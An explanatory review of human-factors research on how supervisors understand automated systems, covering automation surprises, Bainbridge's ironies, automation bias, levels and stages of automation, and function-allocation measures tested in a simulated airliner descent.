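# Function allocation, interface design and training as ways to improve people's understanding of automation

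## What it means to understand an automated system

Automation is the use of a machine to do something that a person did or could do, such as holding an aircraft at an altitude, keeping a car in its lane or regulating the temperature of a chemical reactor. The term covers both machines that follow fixed rules and machines whose behaviour comes from machine learning. In many automated systems, a person stays responsible for the result, watches the machine work and steps in when something goes wrong. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have reported that these supervisors often do not know what the machine is doing.

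Pilots who have difficulty understanding automation ask what it is doing now, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. The questions go back to Earl Wiener, who spent three years studying crews at two US airlines that flew the Boeing 757, then an unusually automated airliner. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported that the pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) extended Wiener's list after their own simulator studies and conversations with crews, who also wanted to know how they had got into a particular mode and how to make the machine stop. For a supervisor, understanding an automated system means having correct answers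 to such questions in time to act on them.

### Supervisory control and its vocabulary

The autopilot that Lawrence Sperry invented in 1912 held heading and altitude. Wang's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* describes how today's autopilots and autothrottles follow three-dimensional paths, manage engine power during take-offs and abandoned landings, and land the aircraft. The pilot now enters a route, an altitude or a speed, the computers move the controls, and the pilot watches the result and then changes the instructions or takes over. Engineers call this supervisory control. A driver who sets a speed and a following distance and lets the car accelerate and brake is doing the same on a smaller scale. The human-machine interface consists of the displays, sounds, controls and forces through which the person and the machine exchange information and instructions.

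Supervisors cannot watch the software run, so they rely on a mental model, an idea of how the system behaves that they use to explain and predict it. For example, a driver may believe that cruise control will brake for any vehicle ahead. If the system ignores stationary vehicles, as some do, the driver's predictions will be correct for months in moving traffic but wrong at the back of a stationary queue. Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship* (2020) quotes a 2014 Flight Safety Foundation guide, which concluded that many pilots poorly understand their autopilots' modes, partly because training stresses correct "button pushing" over accurate mental models.

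A mode is a machine setting that changes the effect of an input or event. For example, lifting a foot from the accelerator slows a car unless cruise control is on, in which case the car holds its speed. After a crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver's account of the mode differed from the investigators' finding. The driver, whose Tesla ran into a house and killed a woman, told police that he had the self-driving software on. Condon (2026) reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the National Transportation Safety Board concluded he had overridden the software by pushing the accelerator hard. That finding does not establish what he believed when he pressed the pedal.

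Situation awareness means knowing the current state of the system and its surroundings, what that state means and what will follow from it. The engineer Mica Endsley's widely used account calls these three parts perception, comprehension and projection. A pilot in a descent reads the altitude, understands that the aircraft is too high for the next point on the route, and foresees that the autopilot will not correct this. Situation awareness differs from a mental model, which is lasting knowledge of how a system works. A pilot with an excellent mental model can still fail to notice which mode is active. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a survey of 14 systematic reviews, includes the objection from critics that the term is only a label for a variety of mental processes.

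An automation surprise is an event in which the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do what the operator expected. In Woods and Sarter's account, it begins when a pilot makes an entry that means something other than intended in the current mode, or when the software changes mode by itself because of its sensor readings and internal logic. From then on, the crew's expectations differ from what the automation is set to do. Crews generally notice this from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, when it flies past the point where it should have started down or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

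Woods and Sarter found that automation is most likely to surprise users when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak. Most of these surprises have no significant consequences because crews usually catch them. An accident generally also requires other factors, such as fatigue or poor crew coordination.

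### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervision is hard. It begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate the operator from the system. The designer automates as much as possible, leaving the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate.

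The operator's remaining work is mainly to check that the automation works and to take over, or call someone who can, when it does not. Taking over requires a manual skill that the operator no longer gets to practise. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while beginners overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. Physical skill decays without practice, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner, unsure whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Operators also tend to be asked to take over when the process is already misbehaving and needs unusual handling, so they need above-average skill at a time when lack of practice has left them below average.

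The ability to diagnose problems decays in the same way. People retrieve knowledge easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They retain little classroom theory without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need time to build a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who must respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

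Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but someone must still notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, if a plant's owners installed a computer because it can weigh more variables faster than a person can, then no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, using the same judgement that the owners considered inadequate.

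Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because the better the automation, the less often operators intervene and the less practice they get on the job. Fifteen years later, airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that they did not have enough time to teach the new aircraft. When training methods improved, competitive pressure led airlines to shorten the course rather than prepare pilots better.

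Bainbridge based the paper's argument on other people's studies, some of which complicate it. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot improved overall control in a busier cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. So automation does not make every task harder. The argument is strongest where failures are rare and the person must respond fast. Bainbridge acknowledged that where alarms are frequent, operators get practice during normal work.

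### Relying on automation too much or too little

Complacency means checking the automation less than its real reliability warrants, so an operator who seldom checks a nearly perfect system and misses its one failure may have been unlucky rather than complacent. Still, operators of systems that fail only once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of error, according to research discussed in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments in which complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

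Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, repeats the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation gave no alert, as when a driver does not brake for a stopped lorry because the collision warning did not sound. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a crew shuts down a healthy engine because a warning system identified the wrong one. The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is relevant to later experiments in which operators practise with automation that fails.

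Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which in practice means relying on automation when it is wrong. Disuse is neglect of automation, including when it is right. They traced disuse mostly to false alarms, which are common when designers forget how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault is present in one of every 10,000 checks, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds in 1 percent of fault-free checks will sound about 101 times in 10,000 checks, and about 100 of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right almost every time but will miss the real fault. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product, which is the problem Bainbridge described as an arbitrary collection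 of tasks.

### How researchers measure understanding

The most direct way to measure understanding is a knowledge test. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19 to 86 percent depending on the event, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. A knowledge test may not show whether people can recall what they know under time pressure, or whether they would think to use it.

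In a prediction test, people say what the system would do if something changed. A tester might describe an aircraft climbing towards 10,000 feet and ask what the autopilot will do if the pilot now selects 8,000. These questions are closer to the ones a supervisor has to answer, but they identify the change that matters, and nobody points it out in flight. People can also answer correctly from a wrong model of the system. A driver may correctly predict that a car will slow for a bend but think it detects the bend with its camera, when the software uses a map. This mistake leads to a wrong prediction only where the map is out of date, so a test built from routine cases will not reveal it.

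Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation at an unpredictable moment, asking participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and comparing their answers with the true state. The best-known version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which has the most extensive evidence of validity among the 38 tools that *Measuring Situation Awareness* covers. It detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that applied it as intended. These figures come from Endsley's own review, and they count the absence of an expected difference as a failure of the tool, although the expectation may have been wrong. The pauses make the method hard to use outside a simulator, and the method cannot show whether a person would have looked for the information unprompted. Asking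 people to rate their own awareness is easier, but the ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness.

Researchers can also record which information the operator checks, by tracking eye movements or logging requests for the data behind a recommendation. These records are useful for studying complacency, because researchers can compare how often people check with how often they need to, given the automation's reliability. Researchers can learn little about comprehension from them, because a person can look at a mode indicator without taking it in, much as Bainbridge's operators copied numbers into a log.

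### Knowing, predicting and acting

A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Knowing means being able to say how the system works or what state it is in. Predicting means working out what it will do next, which takes a sound mental model and the current facts, including the mode. Acting means responding well when the automation fails, which also takes time, working controls and practised skill. Bainbridge's former expert may know the plant thoroughly and foresee the problem, but still make the process oscillate. Conversely, a pilot who disconnects the autopilot at the first sign of anything unusual may recover smoothly without ever learning what caused it.

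Research on situation awareness suggests that awareness and performance are related but separate. In *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) combined 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and task performance, which means awareness scores account for roughly 7 percent of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual effects ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness may predict performance quite well in some settings and not at all in others. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, reports a moderate positive association. Neither result makes awareness worthless, since performance depends on much else. But an experiment in which a new display or course raises awareness scores does not show that people will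 cope better when the automation fails.

### Three ways to improve understanding

Woods and Sarter found several conditions behind automation surprises, and each suggests a remedy. When the automation acts on its own in ways people cannot follow, designers can change the function allocation, which is the division of tasks between person and machine, including who may take over from whom. When feedback is weak, they can make the interface more transparent by displaying what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. If the operator's mental model has gaps, instructors can teach how the automation works and let operators practise with it, including when it fails.

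## How much to automate: stages and levels

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three traditional ways of choosing which tasks to automate. Designers can automate everything they know how to automate and leave people the rest, a practice Bainbridge criticised. They can compare costs and keep a person wherever a person is cheaper. Or they can give each task to whichever does it better, person or machine, which requires an account of what each is good at.

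### The Fitts list

The best-known comparison of human and machine abilities dates from the early days of air traffic control. In 1950 a US government board asked ten psychologists to plan research for a future control system. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts (1951), listed six abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the day: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. It also listed five in which machines were better: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including computing), and doing many things at once.

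The report was more careful than its readers, who often take the list as a rule for automating whatever a machine does better. It cautioned that nobody could foresee the machines that engineers would build. It also warned, 32 years before Bainbridge, that people monitor machines poorly and may not understand the traffic well enough to take over in an emergency. Fitts and the other psychologists therefore wanted operators to have active work and proposed that machines monitor people, for example by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

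*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects six decades of objections to the list. The list ignores fatigue, time pressure and job satisfaction, and it offers no guidance on tasks that people and machines both do well or both do badly. Another objection is that once psychologists can describe exactly how a person performs a task, engineers can in principle build a machine to perform it, so the human column contains only what nobody yet understands. Fitts made this point himself in 1962, and called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Machines can now do some of what the list assigned to humans, such as recognising faces and learning general rules from data.

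De Winter and Dodou still defended the list as a simple and fairly good description of the allocations engineers actually make, not as a procedure for making new ones. This defence is reasonable, but it offers little to a designer who wants operators to understand their automation. The list compares abilities one task at a time and does not cover what people stop noticing, or lose the ability to do, once they have handed a task over.

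### Ten levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) deals with undersea vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate from a distance. An operator could move such an arm directly or give the computer part of the job. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for how much to hand over, which became the standard way to describe automation as a matter of degree.

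In the simplified version that Inagaki reproduces, the person does everything at level 1. The computer lists all possible actions at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests a single one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

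The scale mixes authority with information. Levels 4 to 6 differ in who authorises an action, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns about an action the computer has already taken. An operator has as much control at level 8 as at level 7, but is less likely to know what the computer has done. For anyone concerned with understanding, that difference matters as much as the loss of a veto, but a single number does not distinguish between the two.

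A single number also leaves out which part of the job the machine does. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Inagaki places it at level 4 because it suggests one manoeuvre and the pilots fly it. But the system tracks the other aircraft and predicts the collision without the pilots' help.

### Four stages of a task

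*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing the action. Each stage can be automated to a different level. For example, a hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to the doctor, or have a computer choose the treatment after the doctor makes the diagnosis.

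Imagine a hospital that adds automation one stage at a time for a patient recovering from surgery, keeping the earlier stages as it goes.

| Latest stage automated | What the system does | What the staff still see and do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sounds an alert when blood pressure falls and heart rate rises | See the readings, work out the cause, choose a treatment and give it |
| Analysing information | Combines the readings and reports probable sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection | See the diagnosis, can compare it with the readings, choose a treatment and give it |
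| Selecting an action | Recommends a drug and a dose | See the recommendation, accept or reject it, and set the infusion pump |
| Implementing the action | Starts the pump and adjusts the dose | See that the pump is running, watch the patient and step in if something looks wrong |

Now suppose the system is wrong and the patient is bleeding internally. A doctor who has only the diagnosis must still choose a treatment, and may stop to ask where the infection is. If the system also recommends a drug and dose, the doctor can accept them without asking that question. If it runs the pump as well, the drug may keep the patient's blood pressure up for a while, hiding the sign that would have exposed the mistake. The readings are available throughout, but the staff have less reason to look at them as the system does more.

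Even automation at the earliest stage affects what people can know, because designers can decide for them what deserves attention. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during take-off. To avoid distracting the crew, some airliners hold back the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the crew must commit to flying.

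Researchers combine stages and levels into a ranking called the degree of automation. A system has a higher degree if it has more authority at the same stage, or if it extends to a later stage. The ranking cannot compare a system that has great authority over diagnosis with one that leaves diagnosis to the doctor but offers a choice of treatments, because stages and levels have no common unit. It also gives only an order, so the step from first to second place may be much larger than from second to third.

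### An experiment with three degrees of automation

A higher degree of automation is expected to improve results while the machine works and worsen them when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall further. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested it with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, the students had to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the oxygen and pressure within limits until the repair was complete.

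One group worked by hand, and each of the other three had a different aid. The first aid diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third also carried them out once the student confirmed. All the students began with a 40-minute block of manual work. The aided groups then had three blocks with their aid and a final block without it. Near the end of the fourth block, the last with the aid, it gave one wrong diagnosis. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

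While the aids worked, aided students diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91 percent in the manual group. Students whose aid carried out the actions reported the largest fall in workload and took 20.9 seconds on average to identify a fault and order the repair, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups.

The two kinds of failure had different effects. When the diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it, whereas only 1 of the 14 manual students misjudged the same fault. The degree of automation made no clear difference. The wrong diagnosis misled 43 percent of students who got the diagnosis alone, 50 percent of those who got the list of actions and 36 percent of those whose aid acted for them. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to detect the mistake. They spent less time on each reading than the students who did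 detect it, which suggests that they looked without taking in what they saw.

When students worked without the aid in the final block, the degree of automation did matter, though the effect was weak. Students who had used either of the less automated aids controlled the oxygen better than they had at the start, presumably through practice. Those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse than at the start. All three groups still diagnosed faults as well as before, so the decline was only in handling the system, which only the most automated aid had taken over.

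### What 18 experiments found together

Single experiments like this one are small, and their results conflict. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues therefore combined 18 of them, all published since 1990 and comparing at least two degrees of automation, in a meta-analysis. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by results. Two conditions got the same rank for results if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

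The meta-analysis compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the orders match perfectly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For example, the life-support experiment compared three aids on the return to manual control, which gives three pairs. The two less automated aids tied, and each did better than the most automated one, so two pairs run in the opposite order to the degree of automation. The score is therefore −2, which the formula divides by the square root of 3 × 2 to allow for the tie, giving −0.82. The meta-analysis then averaged such values across experiments.

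| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | As the degree of automation rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.509 | better in 12, no difference in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | worse in 5, not worse in 4 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | worse in 5, no difference in 4, better in 2 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 | lower in 6, no difference in 4, higher in 2 |

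The benefit to routine performance is fairly well established. The evidence for the costs comes from fewer experiments, and their results agree less. The result for situation awareness was only just significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.049), in a test that looked only for a change in the predicted direction. The averages also don't measure the size of the effects. An experiment in which automation halved performance after a failure counts the same as one in which it lowered performance by a few percent, provided both differences were significant, and an experiment too small to detect a real difference counts as finding none.

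Some experiments measured situation awareness by pausing the task and questioning people about it. Others recorded omission, commission or mode errors, which the researchers took as signs of poor awareness. The −0.294 therefore combines what people knew with what they did, and it cannot show whether higher automation made people less aware or only less inclined to check.

In the six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for selecting actions, Onnasch and colleagues found an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a return to manual control. They concluded that the negative effects are most likely when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions, and suggested that this is because choosing actions themselves helps people maintain the awareness they need to take over.

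The −0.90 is the most striking number in the analysis, but it is based on the least evidence. Going by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured a return to manual control, and both came from the same Berlin research group. In one of them, the life-support experiment, students whose aid recommended actions recovered as well as those whose aid only diagnosed. The loss appeared one stage later, when the aid also carried out the actions. This result supports the general trade-off but not the proposed location of the boundary.

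Experiments with wrong advice, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, provide better evidence for that location. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave airline pilots an aid for handling in-flight icing. One version identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended a response. Both versions helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid. The harm was greater with the version that recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in military command decisions, where accuracy fell most when a wrong aid had given one specific recommendation.

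In a counterexample, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used an earlier version of the life-support task and found that people recovered better from a complete failure if their aid had acted by itself unless they vetoed it. These participants had spent more time checking the diagnoses, perhaps because they had less other work to do. Practice effects and differences in time pressure make the result hard to interpret, but it suggests that how much harm automation does depends on what operators do with the time it saves them.

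### When the benefit is worth the cost

If routine performance rises and failure performance falls, the right degree of automation depends on how often the automation fails. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that a system with a low degree of automation scores 90 out of 100 in routine use and 60 when the automation fails, and that a system with a high degree scores 98 and 0. Let p be the share of cases in which the automation fails, and assume that it is the same for both. The average scores are:

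- low degree: 90(1 − p) + 60p = 90 − 30p
- high degree: 98(1 − p) + 0p = 98 − 98p

The high degree is better when 8 is greater than 68p, or when the automation fails in less than about 11.8 percent of cases. If it fails once in 100 cases, the high degree is better, by about 97 to 90. If it fails once in five, the low degree is better, by 84 to about 78.

Suppose a point lost in a failure counts the same as a point lost in normal operation. On these numbers, a designer would then almost always choose more automation, because hardly anyone would put a machine into service that failed in 11.8 percent of cases. If each point lost in a failure counts 1,000 times as much, because a failure can kill people, the threshold drops to 8/60,008, or about one case in 7,500. The decision then depends on how much weight the designer gives to a rare disaster, which no experiment can settle. The failure score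 may also fall as operators lose practice, or rise with a more transparent display.

The calculation also leaves out the mistakes that people make when automation does less. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. When a ground proximity warning sounded, the pilots immediately applied full thrust and climbed, but they did not retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent. Inagaki argues that the aircraft could have avoided the crash if it had retracted the brakes automatically, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. Automatic retraction would be a high level of automation at the last stage of the task, but the action is narrow and its purpose would be obvious to the crew.

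A popular compromise is to choose an intermediate level of automation. Mica Endsley and David Kaber investigated this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) as a way to keep operators involved and so improve their awareness. Onnasch and colleagues found no clear optimum among intermediate levels, since each increase in the degree of automation seemed to bring some benefit and some added risk. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where they may have to take over. A designer can do this by fixing the division of work in advance or by letting it change with the situation, an approach known as adaptive automation.

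### Do levels predict performance in real work?

Kaber later criticized the way researchers use levels. In a 2018 journal debate, he acknowledged that experiments on levels give inconsistent results and called for finer-grained models that fit what operators actually do. He still wanted to keep the approach, because levels are convenient and designers have nothing better.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that he should consider giving it up. They had spent about twenty years running realistic simulator studies of complex process control, and had found the models of little use in predicting the results. They pointed out that most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, often on laboratory tasks learnable in a few hours. They then described the four experiments that used military personnel, air traffic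 controllers or airline pilots, and added one of their own with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale control room simulator.

These five results do not fit the predicted pattern. A higher degree of automation improved routine performance for the pilots, worsened it for one military group, and made no difference for the other military group, the controllers or the nuclear operators. None of the experiments found that more automation reduced situation awareness. Among the nuclear operators, who worked with four levels of automated procedures, awareness increased with automation, and the effect was large. Onnasch and colleagues had reported that expertise did not change the trade-off, but they had too few experiments with experts to test that properly.

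The objection is a strong reason not to apply the averages directly to a control room, but it is weaker evidence that the trade-off disappears among experts. Of the five experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers seems to have measured a return to manual control. It found no effect, but a single null result cannot rule one out. The pilots' result covers only routine performance, and the same experiment found that wrong advice did more harm when the aid was more automated, as the trade-off predicts. Too few researchers had tested experts with failing automation to settle whether the trade-off holds for them.

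Jamieson and Skraaning also argued that levels do not fit the equipment. In 2013, a US government working group on flight deck automation reported that several airlines had started with policies that ranked their automation in fixed levels. The airlines dropped the rankings after using them, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and navigation computer in many ways that have no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present had found levels useful for design, and nobody said yes. The car industry has adopted levels, but its standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in how the car moves.

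In their view, finer levels would not help. A finer model needs more data on how people perform in each setting, and Harold Price predicted in 1985 that such data would probably never exist. After 65 years of unreliable predictions, they thought the cause was more likely to be a wrong concept than a lack of facts. Christopher Wickens, who had helped to develop the stages and was an author of the meta-analysis, disagreed in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns about using it in design.

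The two positions differ more on prediction than on practice. A designer can use the stages to ask what an operator will no longer see or decide, as in the hospital example, without believing that a rank will predict how that operator performs. Designers then face harder questions. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinated the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should give that system instructions. They found nothing useful on either question in the research on levels.

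## Dividing the work so that a person can follow it

Two systems can automate the same amount of work and still differ in how easy they are to follow, because tasks depend on one another. Suppose a pilot controls an aircraft's pitch by hand while an automatic throttle controls its speed. Changes in thrust also affect pitch, so the pilot has to keep correcting for what the throttle has just done. If the pilot controlled both pitch and speed, the machine could do the same amount of work on an unrelated task without interfering.

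In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) use this case to argue that designers must consider how tasks fit together as well as whether a person or a machine is better at each one. Every person and machine in a team must be able to do each assigned task, and to do all their tasks together when the work gets busy. The team must be able to manage the coordination that the division requires, and the division must suit the pace and order of the work. Designers should also choose the division deliberately, before they build the technology.

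Feigh and Pritchett distinguish taskwork, which is the work itself, from teamwork, which is the coordination. Holding a heading is taskwork, while checking that the autopilot has accepted the right heading is teamwork, because the check exists only when the pilot and the autopilot divide the job.

### Measuring how well a division fits together

Feigh and Pritchett, with So-Young Kim and others at Georgia Tech, turned these requirements into measures that designers can use to compare ways of dividing the work. Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the final report to NASA on a project that ran from 2006 to 2010, sets out eight of these measures. Five relate most directly to whether a person can follow the automation.

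Coherence is the extent to which the tasks of each person or machine form a recognisable whole. Managing all communication with air traffic control, for example, is a coherent job for a pilot. If the pilot instead gets only the tasks left over after automation, as in the designs Bainbridge criticised, those tasks may have no common purpose to guide decisions when something unexpected happens.

Another measure compares who carries out a task (authority) with who answers for the result (responsibility). If the flight computer steers the aircraft along its route but the pilot answers for any mistake, the pilot has to monitor the computer. Feigh and Pritchett point out that companies and courts cannot hold a machine to account, so a person usually keeps the responsibility even when a machine has the authority.

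Interruptions matter because most machines can't detect when a person is busy, as a colleague usually can. The measure counts how often the automation interrupts the person during a task, such as running a checklist.

Automation also has boundary conditions, outside which it cannot do its job. For example, a flight computer programmed with a maximum rate of descent cannot bring the aircraft down to a low altitude in time if the controller gives the instruction too late. The pilot has to recognise such situations as well as monitor the computer in ordinary ones.

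Stability describes how much of their own work people can foresee. A pilot may know that an instruction to descend is coming but not when, or may not expect an instruction at all. The measure is the share of the pilot's actions that are unexpected or have unknown timing, so a lower share means more stable work.

### A simulated descent into Los Angeles

Johnson's team calculated these measures with a computer model of an airliner descending from 31,000 feet to land at Los Angeles. They arranged the work as a hierarchy of 21 functions, from goals such as landing safely down to jobs such as controlling the heading. Each of the lowest functions consists of actions, such as lowering the flaps or dialling in an altitude. For every action, the model records who performs it, who is responsible for it, how long it takes, how important it is, which information it uses or changes, and when it is next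 due. The program repeatedly runs whichever action is due first and schedules its next run, until the flight ends.

The pilot is also simulated, with a limit of three, seven or 50 actions at once (50 is effectively no limit). When actions exceed the limit, the pilot delays or interrupts the least important ones, which are mostly monitoring. The pilot works in one of three styles: reacting to immediate needs, monitoring as procedures require, or looking ahead for problems.

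The team compared four divisions of work. In the most automated one, which did not yet exist, controllers would send instructions straight to the flight computer. The simulations covered ten scenarios: a normal descent and three versions each of a late instruction to descend, an unexpected change of route and a tailwind. Combining these with the four divisions, three limits and three styles gave 360 flights.

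| | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's part in managing the flight path | Checks the instructions the computer receives | Receives instructions and programs the computer | Sets altitude and speed while the computer follows the route | Sets heading, altitude and speed for the autopilot |
| Functions that belong wholly to pilot or machine | 14 of 21 (67%) | 15 of 21 (71%) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
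| Functions the machine performs but the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interrupted checklists or briefings per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Pilot's actions per flight, with no effective limit | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |

Automating one more job made the division of work less coherent. In the mostly automated version, the pilot handles all communication with controllers. The highly automated version splits communication between the computer and the pilot. The computer receives the controllers' instructions, but the pilot still confirms them and responds when one controller hands the flight over to the next.

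The mixed version, which resembles the intermediate levels of automation that designers often favour as a compromise, gave the pilot the most to do. The pilot had to set the altitude and speed, as in the mostly manual version, and also monitor the computer's route-following, as in the automated ones. The mixed version required significantly more actions than the two automated versions, but not significantly more than the mostly manual one. The pilot spent about as much time working in the highly automated version as in the mostly manual one, but spent much more of that time monitoring.

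The mostly manual version was the most coherent and left no gap between responsibility and authority. The pilot also foresaw a larger share of the work in this version and the mixed one than in the automated versions. But these two versions interrupted the pilot about five times as often as the automated ones, apparently because the aircraft's speed strayed further from the plan and set off more alerts. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), a journal paper on the same measures, advises considering the measures together because they may conflict.

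No version flew best in every scenario. After a late instruction to descend, the aircraft broke fewer altitude and speed restrictions in the mixed and mostly manual versions, because the pilot could immediately command a steeper descent. The flight computer kept to its programmed limit unless the pilot reprogrammed it. In the tailwind, the computer's constant small corrections worked better than the pilot's occasional ones.

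These results depend on the modellers' choices. They treated the certified autopilot as responsible for holding the heading, airspeed and vertical speed. Making the pilot responsible for those as well would be closer to Feigh and Pritchett's own view of responsibility, and it raises the mismatches from 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 5, 4 and 3. The order stays the same, but the mostly manual version no longer has a perfect score. The coherence scores differ by only one or two functions, and another modeller might have divided the work into a different set of functions. The simulated pilot neglected monitoring under pressure because the modellers had given monitoring a low priority, although this is a plausible assumption about real pilots.

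Johnson's team considered the measures valid because they reproduced problems researchers already knew about. The simulation does not show that real pilots understand a more coherent division of work better, but designers can use it to spot an awkward division before they build anything.

### Why a machine does not simply replace a person

The simulation treats coordination as extra work, an idea that Sidney Dekker and David Woods had developed in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). The title refers to lists, like Fitts's, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argued that such lists rest on the false assumption that a machine can take over one of a person's tasks without changing the rest of the job.

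According to Dekker and Woods, a person who works with automation has to instruct the machine, monitor it, interpret what it is doing and judge when to step in. These new tasks require new knowledge and create new ways to make mistakes. People also change their routines to suit the machine, often in ways its designers did not expect. Dekker and Woods therefore thought designers should spend less effort on deciding who does what and more on how people and machines will work together.

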